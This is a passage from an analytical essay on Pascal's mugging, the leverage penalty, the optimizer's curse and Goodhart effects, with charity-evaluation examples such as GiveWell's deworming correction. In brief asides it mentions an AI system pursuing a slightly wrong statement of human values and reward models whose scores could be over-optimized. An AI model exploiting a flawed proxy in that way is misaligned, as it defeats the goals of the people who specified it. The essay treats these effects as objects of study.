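The theorem doesn't apply directly to a funder, because nobody considers every computable hypothesis and a spreadsheet of 50 scenarios will always give a finite total. But if the values have no limit, that total may depend almost entirely on which of the stranger scenarios somebody thought to include.

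### The leverage penalty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for assigning lower prior probabilities to claims with larger payoffs. He proposed that disasters affecting many people have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a great many others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should begin by doubting it. This reduction in probability became known as the leverage penalty.

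*Pascal's Muggle* gives a way to count such people. Suppose that any event depends on the decisions of at most ten people, and that events of this kind settle each person's fate at most ten times. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 decision-makers. In a population of $M$ people there are at most $100M$ links between a decision-maker and someone whose fate they decide. A person who decides the fate of $N$ others uses up $N$ of those links, so there can be at most $100M/N$ such people. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore

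$$P(\text{deciding the fate of } N \text{ people}) \le \frac{100}{N}$$

The figures of ten are arbitrary, but any fixed figures give a probability inversely proportional to $N$. Unlike the formulas that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tried, this one follows from a fact about populations, so he could believe it even if he had never met a mugger.

Hanson's argument fits Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens other people, better than Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. To cover Bostrom's case, one would have to count days instead of people and argue that few days can decide what happens on $10^{18}$ others. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also objects that in an infinite universe everybody could influence $N$ people, because there would always be more people, and cosmologists can't rule out such a universe.

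The essay also objects that the penalty is too pessimistic about ordinary problems. If humanity lasts for many centuries, a solution to global warming would affect trillions of people, so the penalty would require people alive now to start from odds of about a trillion to one against their being able to solve it. The objection is less serious if evidence can easily overcome such odds.

### Could any evidence be enough?

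Yudkowsky tests the penalty with a story. A stranger asks for five dollars and offers to save a googolplex lives. The listener replies that the chance of being able to save that many people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears a hole in the sky. The listener still refuses, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome a prior that small.

A few days later, a colleague at the listener's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent those descendants from existing, so if the equations are right, people today can affect a googolplex lives. The listener concludes that the equations must be wrong. This seems a worse error than refusing the five dollars, because the listener is rejecting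 well-supported physics for what it implies about the importance of people on Earth.

This result doesn't hold for smaller stakes. One bit of evidence is an observation twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each bit doubles the odds, so $n$ bits multiply them by $2^n$. A trillion-to-one prior, as in the global warming case, needs about 40 bits to reach even odds. A stake of $10^{50}$ lives, with a prior of about $10^{-50}$, needs about 166 bits.

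Yudkowsky also works out a figure for the real universe, supposing that it could support $10^{80}$ centuries of life and that the hundred billion or so humans who have lived on Earth so far may determine whether it does. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about $10^{-68}$, and overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence. He thinks looking around the room provides that much evidence, because hardly any of those centuries would contain the experiences of a human on the early Earth.

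Offsetting the penalty on a claim that $10^{50}$ lives are at stake takes about 166 bits of evidence. Eyes take in about a million bits of data a second, but data count as evidence only if they would look different were the hypothesis false. People can easily collect 166 bits of evidence about where and when they are living. Collecting that much from a new, untested argument would be much harder, since a single mistake could run through all its steps. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out believing such a claim, but how much evidence a particular argument adds is still a matter of judgement.

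For a claim about a googolplex lives, the listener would need more than $10^{100}$ bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that the strongest evidence anyone could receive in a century has a likelihood ratio of $10^{10^{26}}$ to one, and he calls that estimate absurdly generous. The original mugging involves numbers larger than a googolplex.

### Paying without believing

The listener might still hand over the money. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth. If the prior was $1/N$, the probability is now about $10^9/N$, and the expected number of lives saved is

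$$N \times \frac{10^9}{N} = 10^9$$

The listener should pay however much the stranger promises, since only the strength of the evidence matters. Although this behaviour looks sensible, the listener pays while almost certain that the money will do nothing. Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "a bit suspicious".

Yudkowsky says that if he saw the sky open, he would instead conclude that his prior had been a mistake and start to take the stranger seriously. The mugger in his dialogue has a good answer. If evidence of at most $10^{10^{26}}$ to one would persuade you, then by Bayes' theorem your credence must already be around $10^{-10^{26}}$ or higher. Multiplying that by a googolplex lives gives an enormous expected value, so you should pay now, before the sky opens. Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent, but defends it by saying that a reasoner with limited computing power can't foresee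 everything its assumptions imply.

That defence is reasonable for a person, who may well have set the prior badly, but it doesn't remove the conflict for an ideal reasoner. When the stakes are larger than the factor by which any evidence could raise the odds, a prior low enough to justify keeping the wallet is also too low for any evidence to overcome.

A more practical weakness of the leverage penalty is that it makes the size of the promise irrelevant without making the promise worthless. At a credence of exactly $1/N$, the stranger's offer saves one expected life for five dollars before he has shown any evidence, which is 1,100 times better than GiveWell's estimate for bednets. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the listener bargains the price down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. The expected value also does not converge when summed over all values of $N$, because a $1/N$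 chance of saving $N$ lives adds one expected life for each value.

Yudkowsky proposes applying both the leverage penalty and the simplicity penalty, so that each hypothesis adds about $2^{-K}$ lives instead of one. He expects the total to converge, but he offered this as his best current idea and later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

### The number as evidence about the speaker

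There is one more place where the necessary scepticism might come from. The mugger's words are themselves evidence, and Pascal can ask what they tell him about the man. Bostrom's mugger says that his assertion must count at least a little in favour of its truth. He has a point, if people with magic powers are more likely to claim them than people without. But the *size* of the promise has to be judged separately. By Bayes' theorem, when Pascal hears a promise of $V$ days, his odds that the man is honest are multiplied by

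$$\frac{P(\text{promises } V \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{promises } V \mid \text{lying})}$$

A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one. If liars and honest speakers are equally likely to promise $10^{18}$ days, and equally likely to promise $10^{36}$, then raising the promise from $10^{18}$ to $10^{36}$ makes the claim neither more nor less credible. But it multiplies the payoff by $10^{18}$. To keep the expected payoff from growing, Pascal needs the probability that an honest speaker would promise that number, divided by the probability that a liar would, to fall by at least the same factor.

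The ratio does fall when the mugger promises money, because a liar can promise more than an honest man could pay. But an honest magician with unlimited powers could deliver whatever he promised. Pascal might still be suspicious because the mugger promised 2,000 times the wallet's contents just after Pascal gave odds of one in 1,000, and $10^{18}$ days of life just after he gave odds of one in $10^{16}$. A swindler would choose his numbers that way, but an honest magician who wanted the wallet would also have to offer enough to beat Pascal's odds, so the pattern is weaker evidence of a swindle than it looks.

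Suppose one liar in a million would promise a googolplex days. For Pascal's credence to fall in proportion to the number of days promised, the probability that an honest magician would name that number would need to have about a googol zeros after the decimal point. Nothing Pascal knows about magicians could justify a probability that small. A magician who wanted a human to understand him would probably use the same short names for large numbers that liars do. Pascal can reasonably lower his credence a thousandfold or a millionfold because the number is suspicious, but the mugger can offset this by adding a few zeros to the number of days.

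The rest of the scepticism has to come from the prior. For stakes up to about $10^{80}$ lives, Pascal can doubt a claim in proportion to its size and still be open to evidence. For a googolplex of lives, he has to choose between a prior that no experience could overcome and one that lets the mugger exploit him, unless he limits how much an outcome can be worth or stops maximising expected value.

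## Why does the highest estimate tend to be wrong even when nobody lies?

The highest of 200 honest estimates is still likely to be too high. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and doubting people's motives won't protect a funder from it. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and measured it in some simple cases. They define an option's true value as what an analyst with unlimited time and money would calculate. A real analysis might cost $50,000 where a complete one would cost millions, so its results contain errors.

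Their basic example has three options, all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one separately. The errors follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. The analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average.

A short calculation gives this figure. Two independent errors of this kind differ by $2/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about 1.13. Among three estimates, the distance from the lowest to the highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, because the widest gap equals the other two added together. That distance therefore averages $3/\sqrt{\pi}$. Since the errors are symmetrical around 0, the highest estimate is on average half that distance above it:

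$$E[\text{highest estimate}] = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85$$

The option the analyst picked is worth 0, so the average disappointment (its estimate minus its true value) is also 0.85. If the standard deviation were 1,000 lives, the average disappointment would be about 850 lives.

Each of the three estimates is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero if the analyst made it many times. But the funder acts only on the highest estimate, and an option is more likely to rank highest when the analyst has overestimated it.

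The result doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof for any unbiased estimates. Let $\hat{v}$ stand for an estimate and $v$ for a true value, let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $j$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat{v}_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat{v}_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat{v}_j - v_j$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $j$, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than $i$'s. The last quantity is the error in the estimate for one fixed option, which averages 0, so the disappointment on the left averages at least 0.

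The disappointment grows with the number of options, but each additional option adds less. In Smith and Winkler's figures, it rises from 0.56 standard deviations with two options to 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 2.75 for 200. If each of the funder's 200 proposals would truly save 1,000 lives, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 300 lives, the highest estimate would be about 1,825.

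Real differences between the options reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler tried three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Their published figures for this case were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the right ones:

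| Gap between options ($\Delta$) | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment | Figure first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four and still overestimates it by more than half a standard deviation on average.

Errors that the options share inflate the highest estimate less. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 10 lives. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, so on average the chosen option looks 5 lives better than it is. If both estimates always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero. Estimates for several ways of developing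 one oil field may share errors like this, since they all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there.

The estimated values of proposals to prevent extinction may all depend on the same guess about how many people could live in the future. An error in that guess would hardly change how the proposals rank against each other, but it would make all of them look better or worse compared with bednets.

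### When the noisiest option wins

If the estimates are equally noisy and the funder knows nothing else about the proposals, the proposal with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the funder should expect it to fall short of that estimate. When some estimates are much noisier than others, picking the highest can be a bad way to choose.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on an online reference site, gives an example with ten options. Five are truly worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. According to the page, one of the bad options is likely to have the highest estimate.

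The highest of the five good estimates averages about 12. A bad option beats that if its error is greater than about 32, roughly a third of a standard deviation, which happens 37% of the time. The chance that all five bad options fall short is $0.63^5$, about 10%, so a bad option has the highest estimate nine times in ten. The highest estimate overall averages about 99, and the true value of the option it belongs to averages about −17. A funder who ignored the estimates and picked at random would average −5.

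The result depends on how noisy the bad options are:

| Standard deviation of errors on the bad options | Chance that a bad option wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 9.9 |
| 20 | 24% | 3 |
| 50 | 78% | −13 |
| 100 | 90% | −17 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 does almost no harm, because it is small compared with the 30-point gap between good and bad options. If the standard deviation is 50, the funder would do better choosing at random than picking the highest estimate.

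Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Someone who searches hard for a high score on a proxy tends to find the cases where the proxy is most wrong. Arbital applies the idea to an AI system that pursues a slightly wrong statement of human values, but it applies equally to a funder comparing proposals. Even a funder who reads only one proposal may be seeing the result of an informal search, because other people may have already compared dozens and forwarded the most impressive.

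A published estimate in global health shows how large an honest error can be. The second *Disease Control Priorities* report, funded by the Gates Foundation, compared the costs of many treatments and put treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). That made deworming look like one of the most cost-effective ways to improve health. According to GiveWell, the figure was used in the most-cited paper in the journal *International Health*, in an editorial by a co-founder of a network for neglected tropical diseases, and by several charity evaluators, including GiveWell itself. Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases* names the report as one of the main sources for its early deworming recommendation.

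GiveWell examined the calculation in 2011 because the result didn't fit what it knew about the costs and effects of deworming. It concluded that several errors together had made the treatment look about 100 times more cost-effective than it was. GiveWell's corrected regional figures run from $77 in East Asia and the Pacific to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa, which would put the overstatement between 23 and 121 times. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from one symptom of one disease, which the calculation treated as about 20 times more severe than experts believed. GiveWell thought that a worm specialist who read the details would have noticed this.

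These were mistakes in a calculation rather than chance variation in a trial, but selection works on any error that differs from one option to another. If the mistakes had instead made deworming look 100 times *worse*, the published cost would have been between $8,000 and $41,000 per life-year, and charity evaluators would have had little reason to recommend the treatment or check the figure. One case can't show how often this happens, especially a case that GiveWell examined because it looked wrong, but it does show that an error of two orders of magnitude can get into a major report on a treatment studied in trials. GiveWell could also compare the figure with outside knowledge, which an evaluator of extinction risks mostly lacks.

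### When a higher bar stops helping

A disappointed funder might raise the funding bar so that only the highest estimates pass. Whether this works depends on how common very large errors are.

Write the estimate as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, both measured from their averages. If both follow bell curves with the same spread and are independent, then on average half of any estimate is real. An estimate of 4 goes with an average true value of 2, and an estimate of 10 with an average of 5. The funder gets half of what the estimates promise, but a higher bar still brings in better proposals.

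Suppose the true values of health programmes average 10, with a standard deviation of 3. Analysts estimate them perfectly except in one case in 1,000, where a mistake adds 100 to the estimate.

| Minimum estimate | Average true value of programmes that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| 15 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 |
| 25 | 10.0 |

At a bar of 15, about 48 programmes in 1,000 deserve to pass and one passes because of a slip. At 25, fewer than one programme in a million deserves to pass, so almost every programme that passes does so because of a slip. The funder is then choosing programmes no better than average, and would have done better to keep the bar at 15.

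If every slip were the same size, a bar above 110 would help again, because a slip alone could no longer clear it. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than under a bell curve, a slip can be large enough to clear any bar.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, state the general result. They assume that $X$ is heavy-tailed in a precise sense ("subexponential") and that very high true values are much rarer than very large errors. More exactly, as $t$ grows, the chance of an error above $t$ divided by the chance of a true value above $t$ has to grow faster than $t$ itself. Then

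$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

As the funder raises the threshold $t$, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average for all options. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart". It is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which nobody is trying to cheat.

How much of a high estimate is error depends on the shape of the tails. Suppose an estimate of 100 is the sum of a true value and an error. If both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 50 with an error of 50 is vastly more likely than 100 from one and nothing from the other, so high estimates contain some of each. Thomas and Kwa contrast this with a heavy-tailed curve whose height is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, where 100 from one and nothing from the other is about 60 times as likely as 50 from each.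 If value and error both follow this curve, a very high estimate is almost all value or almost all error, with even odds. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high estimate is almost all error.

They also prove that when the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as with a bell curve, and true value has no upper limit, requiring higher estimates brings in ever better options. If the true values have the heavier tail, a very high estimate mostly reflects true value. Whether a funder should select aggressively therefore depends on the most extreme errors and successes, which are rare and hard to study.

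Both results assume that choosing is like drawing options at random and keeping those above a threshold, and that the error is independent of the true value. Thomas and Kwa call these "two really strong assumptions" and say that real cases violate them. For example, more ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, not because of random noise. For example, a smiling face is good evidence of a happy person, but not in a world full of artificial faces.

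If the errors in the estimates are independent of the options' true values, a funder who picks the highest estimate can expect to do at least as well as one who picks at random. Without that independence, the funder can do worse than random, as in the Arbital example, where the bad options have the noisy estimates.

A comment under the post describes a subtler failure. In its example, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Estimates of ordinary options, those with true values between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other estimates are perfect. If every estimate had errors of that size, raising the bar for funding would keep selecting better options. Here, a very high bar selects mostly ordinary options, because lucky errors lift some of them above the outstanding ones. The comment gives 0 as the limit of the winners' average true value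 as the bar rises. The limit should be 1, because options near 1 need the least luck to pass, but either way the funder misses the outstanding ones. A funder who compares well-studied programmes with speculative ones could be in this position.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and error, and they too assume independence for most of their results. They ask whether a higher score still goes with a better option among the options with the highest scores. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, it does, although the correlation falls very slowly towards zero. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential curve, the correlation reaches zero and stays there, so further selection neither helps nor harms. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

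In the strong form, the correlation between score and true value becomes negative. This can happen when the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which an error ten times as large is rarer by a fixed factor. Suppose the funder considers only options that score 10 or more. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and one worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. Under a power law, the larger the required error, the further actual errors tend to exceed it. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the worthless options that pass score 16.7 on average and the better ones score 16, so a very high score is slight evidence of a worse option. As the minimum score rises, the average true value of the options that pass climbs, then drops sharply, and finally returns to what it would be with no selection.

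They turn this into a rough limit on how selective to be. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal across all the options, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, which most evaluators would consider good, the limit is roughly the top half. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is much too strict in some cases. In another of the paper's examples, where true values also follow a power law, it would set the limit at about one option in 256, but the harm begins only at around one in four million.

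Finding out whether an evaluator's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed takes measurement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the theory to reward models, programs that learn from human ratings to score an AI system's answers. It reports that the measured tails of some reward models' scores were consistent with light-tailed error. That is somewhat reassuring about those models, but not about estimates of speculative risks, which people often make by multiplying several uncertain factors. If each factor may be wrong by some multiple, the error in the product tends to follow a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten but is heavy-tailed on an ordinary scale.

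### Ranking threats to humanity

In June 2026 a blogger simulated what this kind of error would do to a ranking of threats to humanity. In the simulation, a researcher estimates the probability that each of 100 threats, such as engineered bacteria or nuclear war, will cause human extinction. The true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, and risks above a given level become ten times rarer each time that level rises tenfold. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random factor. These factors follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.

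In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the top threat's estimated probability was a median of about 60,000 times its true probability (50,000 in the post's summary).

A calculation by hand comes close to the simulated figure. The largest of 100 errors from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Each standard deviation here is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error makes an estimate about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, too high. The simulated figure is somewhat lower because the highest estimate sometimes comes partly from a true risk above the usual level.

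The same arithmetic roughly predicts the results for other settings. With ten threats, the largest error is about 1.5 standard deviations, or three orders of magnitude, and the simulated overestimate was a factor of about 1,000. With 1,000 threats, it was a factor of about a million. If the standard deviation of the errors were one order of magnitude instead of two, the hand calculation for 100 threats would give an overestimate by a factor of about 300, still enough to make a risk of one in 30,000 look like 1%. Even when the researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top estimate was at least ten times too high.

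In another version, 50 of the threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 were "speculative", with errors of two. The true risks in both groups came from the same distribution. In the median run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. The apparent gap was larger than the hundredfold difference between some published probabilities of AI and nuclear catastrophe.

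The factor of 175 is also easy to reproduce. The largest of 50 errors is about 2.25 standard deviations, which is 4.5 orders of magnitude for the speculative group and 2.25 for the grounded group, a difference of 2.25 orders, or about 178 times. The top grounded threat still tends to be larger in reality than the top speculative one, because a ranking with smaller errors depends more on the threats' true sizes. Unlike the Arbital example, this version doesn't assume that the noisy options are worse, so the difference in noise is enough on its own to put the wrong threat first.

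Nobody has peer-reviewed the model or can check it against true extinction risks, which are unobservable. The blogger estimated the size of forecasters' errors from how widely they disagree, but their actual errors may be larger or smaller than that. For example, forecasters who share a mistaken assumption can agree closely and all be far from the truth.

The assumption about the true risks matters even more. In the model, nine threats in ten have a true probability between one in ten million and one in a million, so the true probabilities vary much less than the errors do. This is close to Smith and Winkler's case of options with equal value, where picking the highest estimate leads to the largest overestimate. The chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about one in 1,000. Anyone who accepts the model's assumption about true risks therefore already believes,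 before the simulation runs, that an estimate of 5% is almost certainly far too high. The blogger also set the floor so that the top estimate would be near 5%, like published ones, so the resemblance is not evidence for the model. Changing the floor would barely affect how many times too high the top estimate is, but it could change the conclusion that the top threat is negligible.

The result is milder if the true risks follow a log-normal curve as wide as the errors. About half of the top threat's lead over a typical threat, counted in orders of magnitude, would then be real. The top threat would be roughly 3,000 times as dangerous as a typical one, and the researcher would overestimate it by a further factor of roughly 3,000. The ranking would still be useful, even though the probability would be badly wrong. The blogger defends the power law by analogy with earthquakes, wars and wildfires,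 whose sizes often follow one. But the model needs a distribution across different kinds of threat rather than different sizes of one kind of event, which weakens the analogy, as the blogger admits.

The effect would also be smaller if the errors were correlated. Half the variance in the errors might come from assumptions common to every threat, such as how easily civilisation recovers from a disaster. If so, the separate errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude, and choosing the highest estimate would add about 3.5 orders instead of five. The shared error would remain and could make every estimate too high or too low.

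Researchers also look harder at a threat once it ranks highest, as GiveWell did with deworming, and scrutiny can remove errors that selection let through. The blogger replies that even a hundredfold correction would leave an overestimate of 500 times, and that participants in one forecasting tournament hardly changed their minds although the organisers paid them to persuade one another. The blogger assumes the original figure of 50,000 is correct, but is right that argument alone can't do what a clinical trial does. Researchers can study asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking orbits, but for a technology that doesn't exist yet, they may only be able to compare one set of assumptions with another.

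The simulation is best read as a warning about choosing the option with the highest estimate when errors are larger than the real differences between options. It doesn't justify dividing any particular published probability by 50,000, but a much smaller overestimate could still change a decision. In the earlier comparison of extinction research with bednets, bednets would come out ahead if the estimate for extinction research were more than eight times too high.

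That changes if the funder counts the $10^{16}$ future lives in Balfour's pub story. Reducing extinction risk by one in a million is then worth $10^{10}$ lives. Dividing that by 60,000 leaves about 170,000, so the research still ranks higher.

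## Can estimates be corrected for their own errors?

Dividing every high estimate by the same number is a crude way to correct for error. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can argued that the charity Deworm the World was worth recommending even if it wasted 26% of its money, since a healthy year of life would then cost $4.60 instead of $3.40. This seemingly cautious allowance for waste was far too small, because the $3.40 came from the calculation that GiveWell later found to be about 100 times too optimistic.

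In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky uses Crouch's argument as an example. He argues for a Bayesian adjustment, which moves an estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and moves it further when the estimate is rougher.

His simplest illustration is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. Its formula in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three real reviews, all five stars, scores 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70 and ranks higher, although its raw average is lower.

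An estimate of a charity's impact has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of its error instead. Suppose that a funder's prior is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the estimate $X$ has errors with standard deviation $e$. Then

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{m/s^2 + X/e^2}{1/s^2 + 1/e^2}$$

The corrected estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. For example, suppose the prior mean and standard deviation are both 1, in whatever unit of good the funder uses, and an analyst estimates that a project is worth 10.

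| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.09 |

In the last row, the error is as large as the estimate. Karnofsky thinks that very rough estimates are usually like this, however high they are, because the chance that they are worthless stays about the same. If $e$ always equals $X$, the formula becomes

$$\text{adjusted value} = 1 + \frac{X - 1}{X^2 + 1}$$

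The adjusted value peaks at about 1.21, when the estimate is 2.4, and then falls as the estimate grows. An estimate of 100 is adjusted to 1.01, and an estimate of a million to almost exactly 1, the value the funder expected before seeing any estimate. This happens because an estimate of a million that could easily be wrong by a million barely helps distinguish a project worth 1 from a project worth 3.

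Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to Pascal's mugging, with a prior mean of 0. The adjusted value of a claim of $X$ is then $X/(X^2+1)$, or slightly less than $1/X$, so a larger threat deserves less attention. Someone who thought a claim of a million had a 99.99% chance of being worthless would still value it at 100, while the formula gives a millionth. With the prior mean of 1 used above, the mugger's offer would be worth about as much as an average grant, which is too high because strangers who demand money surely have a lower average than charities.

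A funder can take a high estimate more seriously if other evidence supports it. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, also from 2011, Karnofsky supposes that several independent estimates all equal $X$, each with an error as large as $X$. If the prior has a mean and standard deviation of 1, three such estimates can raise the adjusted value to 1.5, eight can raise it to 2, and 99 can raise it to 5.5. But cost-effectiveness estimates for one charity are rarely independent, because analysts tend to use the same background data and make the same simplifications. Karnofsky therefore prefers to look for places where he can check a charity's story against the facts.

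The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the first post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but pointed out that this is a view about how to *calculate* expected value and gives no reason to stop maximising it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for Karnofsky, replied that the practical difficulty is still fundamental. He compared relying on explicit expected values to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

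### How quickly should the prior fall?

The longest reply was Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI and seeks donations for that work, paid him to write it. Kaas accepts that noisy estimates should shrink, but argues that they shrink enough to rule out work on existential risk only if the prior gives very large benefits almost no probability.

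He begins with an example in which the adjustment works well. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets". There is a 49.99% chance that they are useless, a 50% chance that they are worth 1, and a 0.01% chance that they are worth 100. An analysis gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. It is therefore four times as likely to answer 100 if metawidgets are worth 100 as it is if they are not. An answer of 100 raises their expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54, and most of that still comes from the possibility that they are worth 1.

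Three independent analyses that all gave 100 would multiply the odds by 64, and the large benefit would then contribute more than the modest one. It would also contribute more after a single analysis if it were worth 10,000 and its prior probability were still 0.01%. So the reassuring result depends on larger benefits having smaller priors, as it did with the mugger's promises.

A bell-curve prior makes large benefits extremely improbable. Kaas notes that under such a prior, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about $10^{22}$ times less likely than the mean. He imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if an enormous benefit is real and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to believe in the benefit after a few dozen heads in a row. Someone with a bell-curve prior would need about 72 heads if the benefit were ten standard deviations from the mean, and about 720,000 if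 it were a thousand.

Charities have differed more in cost-effectiveness than a bell curve allows. In a comment on Karnofsky's second post, Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. No evidence could convince someone with a bell-curve prior of this, because a hoax or a systematic error would always seem more likely to them. Shulman also derived what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument" from the prior. If humanity had a good chance of a vast future, tracking asteroids would have been enormously cost-effective. The prior makes that almost impossible, so someone who held it would have to conclude that humanity is doomed, which Shulman thought was an absurd thing to infer from a view about charities.

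Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a bell curve for lives saved, and suggested using one for the logarithm of lives saved. This changes the result more than he acknowledged. Suppose the typical project is worth 1, the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the errors have a standard deviation of two. The adjustment then divides the number of orders of magnitude by five, so an estimate of $10^{10}$ shrinks to a median of $10^2$.

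The median isn't the expected value, however. Kaas, following another commenter, points out that values above the middle of a logarithmic curve raise the average more than values below it lower the average. Here the average is 8.3 times the median:

| Estimate | Median after adjustment | Expected value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 10 | 83 |
| $10^{10}$ | 100 | 830 |
| $10^{20}$ | 10,000 | 83,000 |
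| $10^{50}$ | $10^{10}$ | $8.3 \times 10^{10}$ |

The correction is drastic, but the adjusted value still grows without limit. Making a claim 32 times larger doubles its expected value. This is the case where $a$ is 0.8 in the earlier formula for Pascal's credence, so the mugger has to promise more but can still succeed. If the prior were instead the original bell curve, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, an estimate of $10^{10}$ with the same errors would be adjusted to about 1.8, and an estimate of $10^{100}$ to about 3.9.

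The table's results depend on the shape of the prior and on the assumption that errors stay at two orders of magnitude however large the claim becomes. Suppose instead that an analyst reaches a high estimate by multiplying uncertain factors, each of which adds one order of magnitude to the estimate and an independent error of one order. An estimate of $10^{10}$ then has an expected value of about 90 after adjustment, and further factors can never raise it above about 140. If errors grow in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude, the adjusted value eventually falls back towards the prior, as in Karnofsky's original model. This fall seems right for a mugger, whose number has no connection with the facts, but less clearly right for an analyst whose estimate is high partly because eight billion people are alive.

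Karnofsky thought that his conclusions would hold under any reasonable prior on which the probability of doing at least $X$ good falls faster than $X$ rises. Kaas tests this with a power law for the number of lives a charity can save with a million dollars. Every charity saves at least ten, one in 1,000 saves at least 1,000, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. This prior falls fast enough to meet Karnofsky's condition, but Kaas thinks evidence could overcome it. Most charities are obviously not contenders, and people routinely overcome odds longer than one in a million when they recognise a friend in a foreign city.

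He adds that a donor would do better than the 1,000-life charity by narrowing the million down to a list of 100. By his own figures, this would only match the charity, because a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives is worth 1,000. Still, getting from one in a million to one in 100 takes about 13 bits of evidence, far less than the hundreds of bits that the leverage penalty can require. The disagreement is therefore about whether arguments for a speculative project provide those 13 bits. A face is good evidence of who someone is because the observer has seen many faces and learned how rarely strangers look alike, but nobody has comparable experience with projects to prevent extinction.

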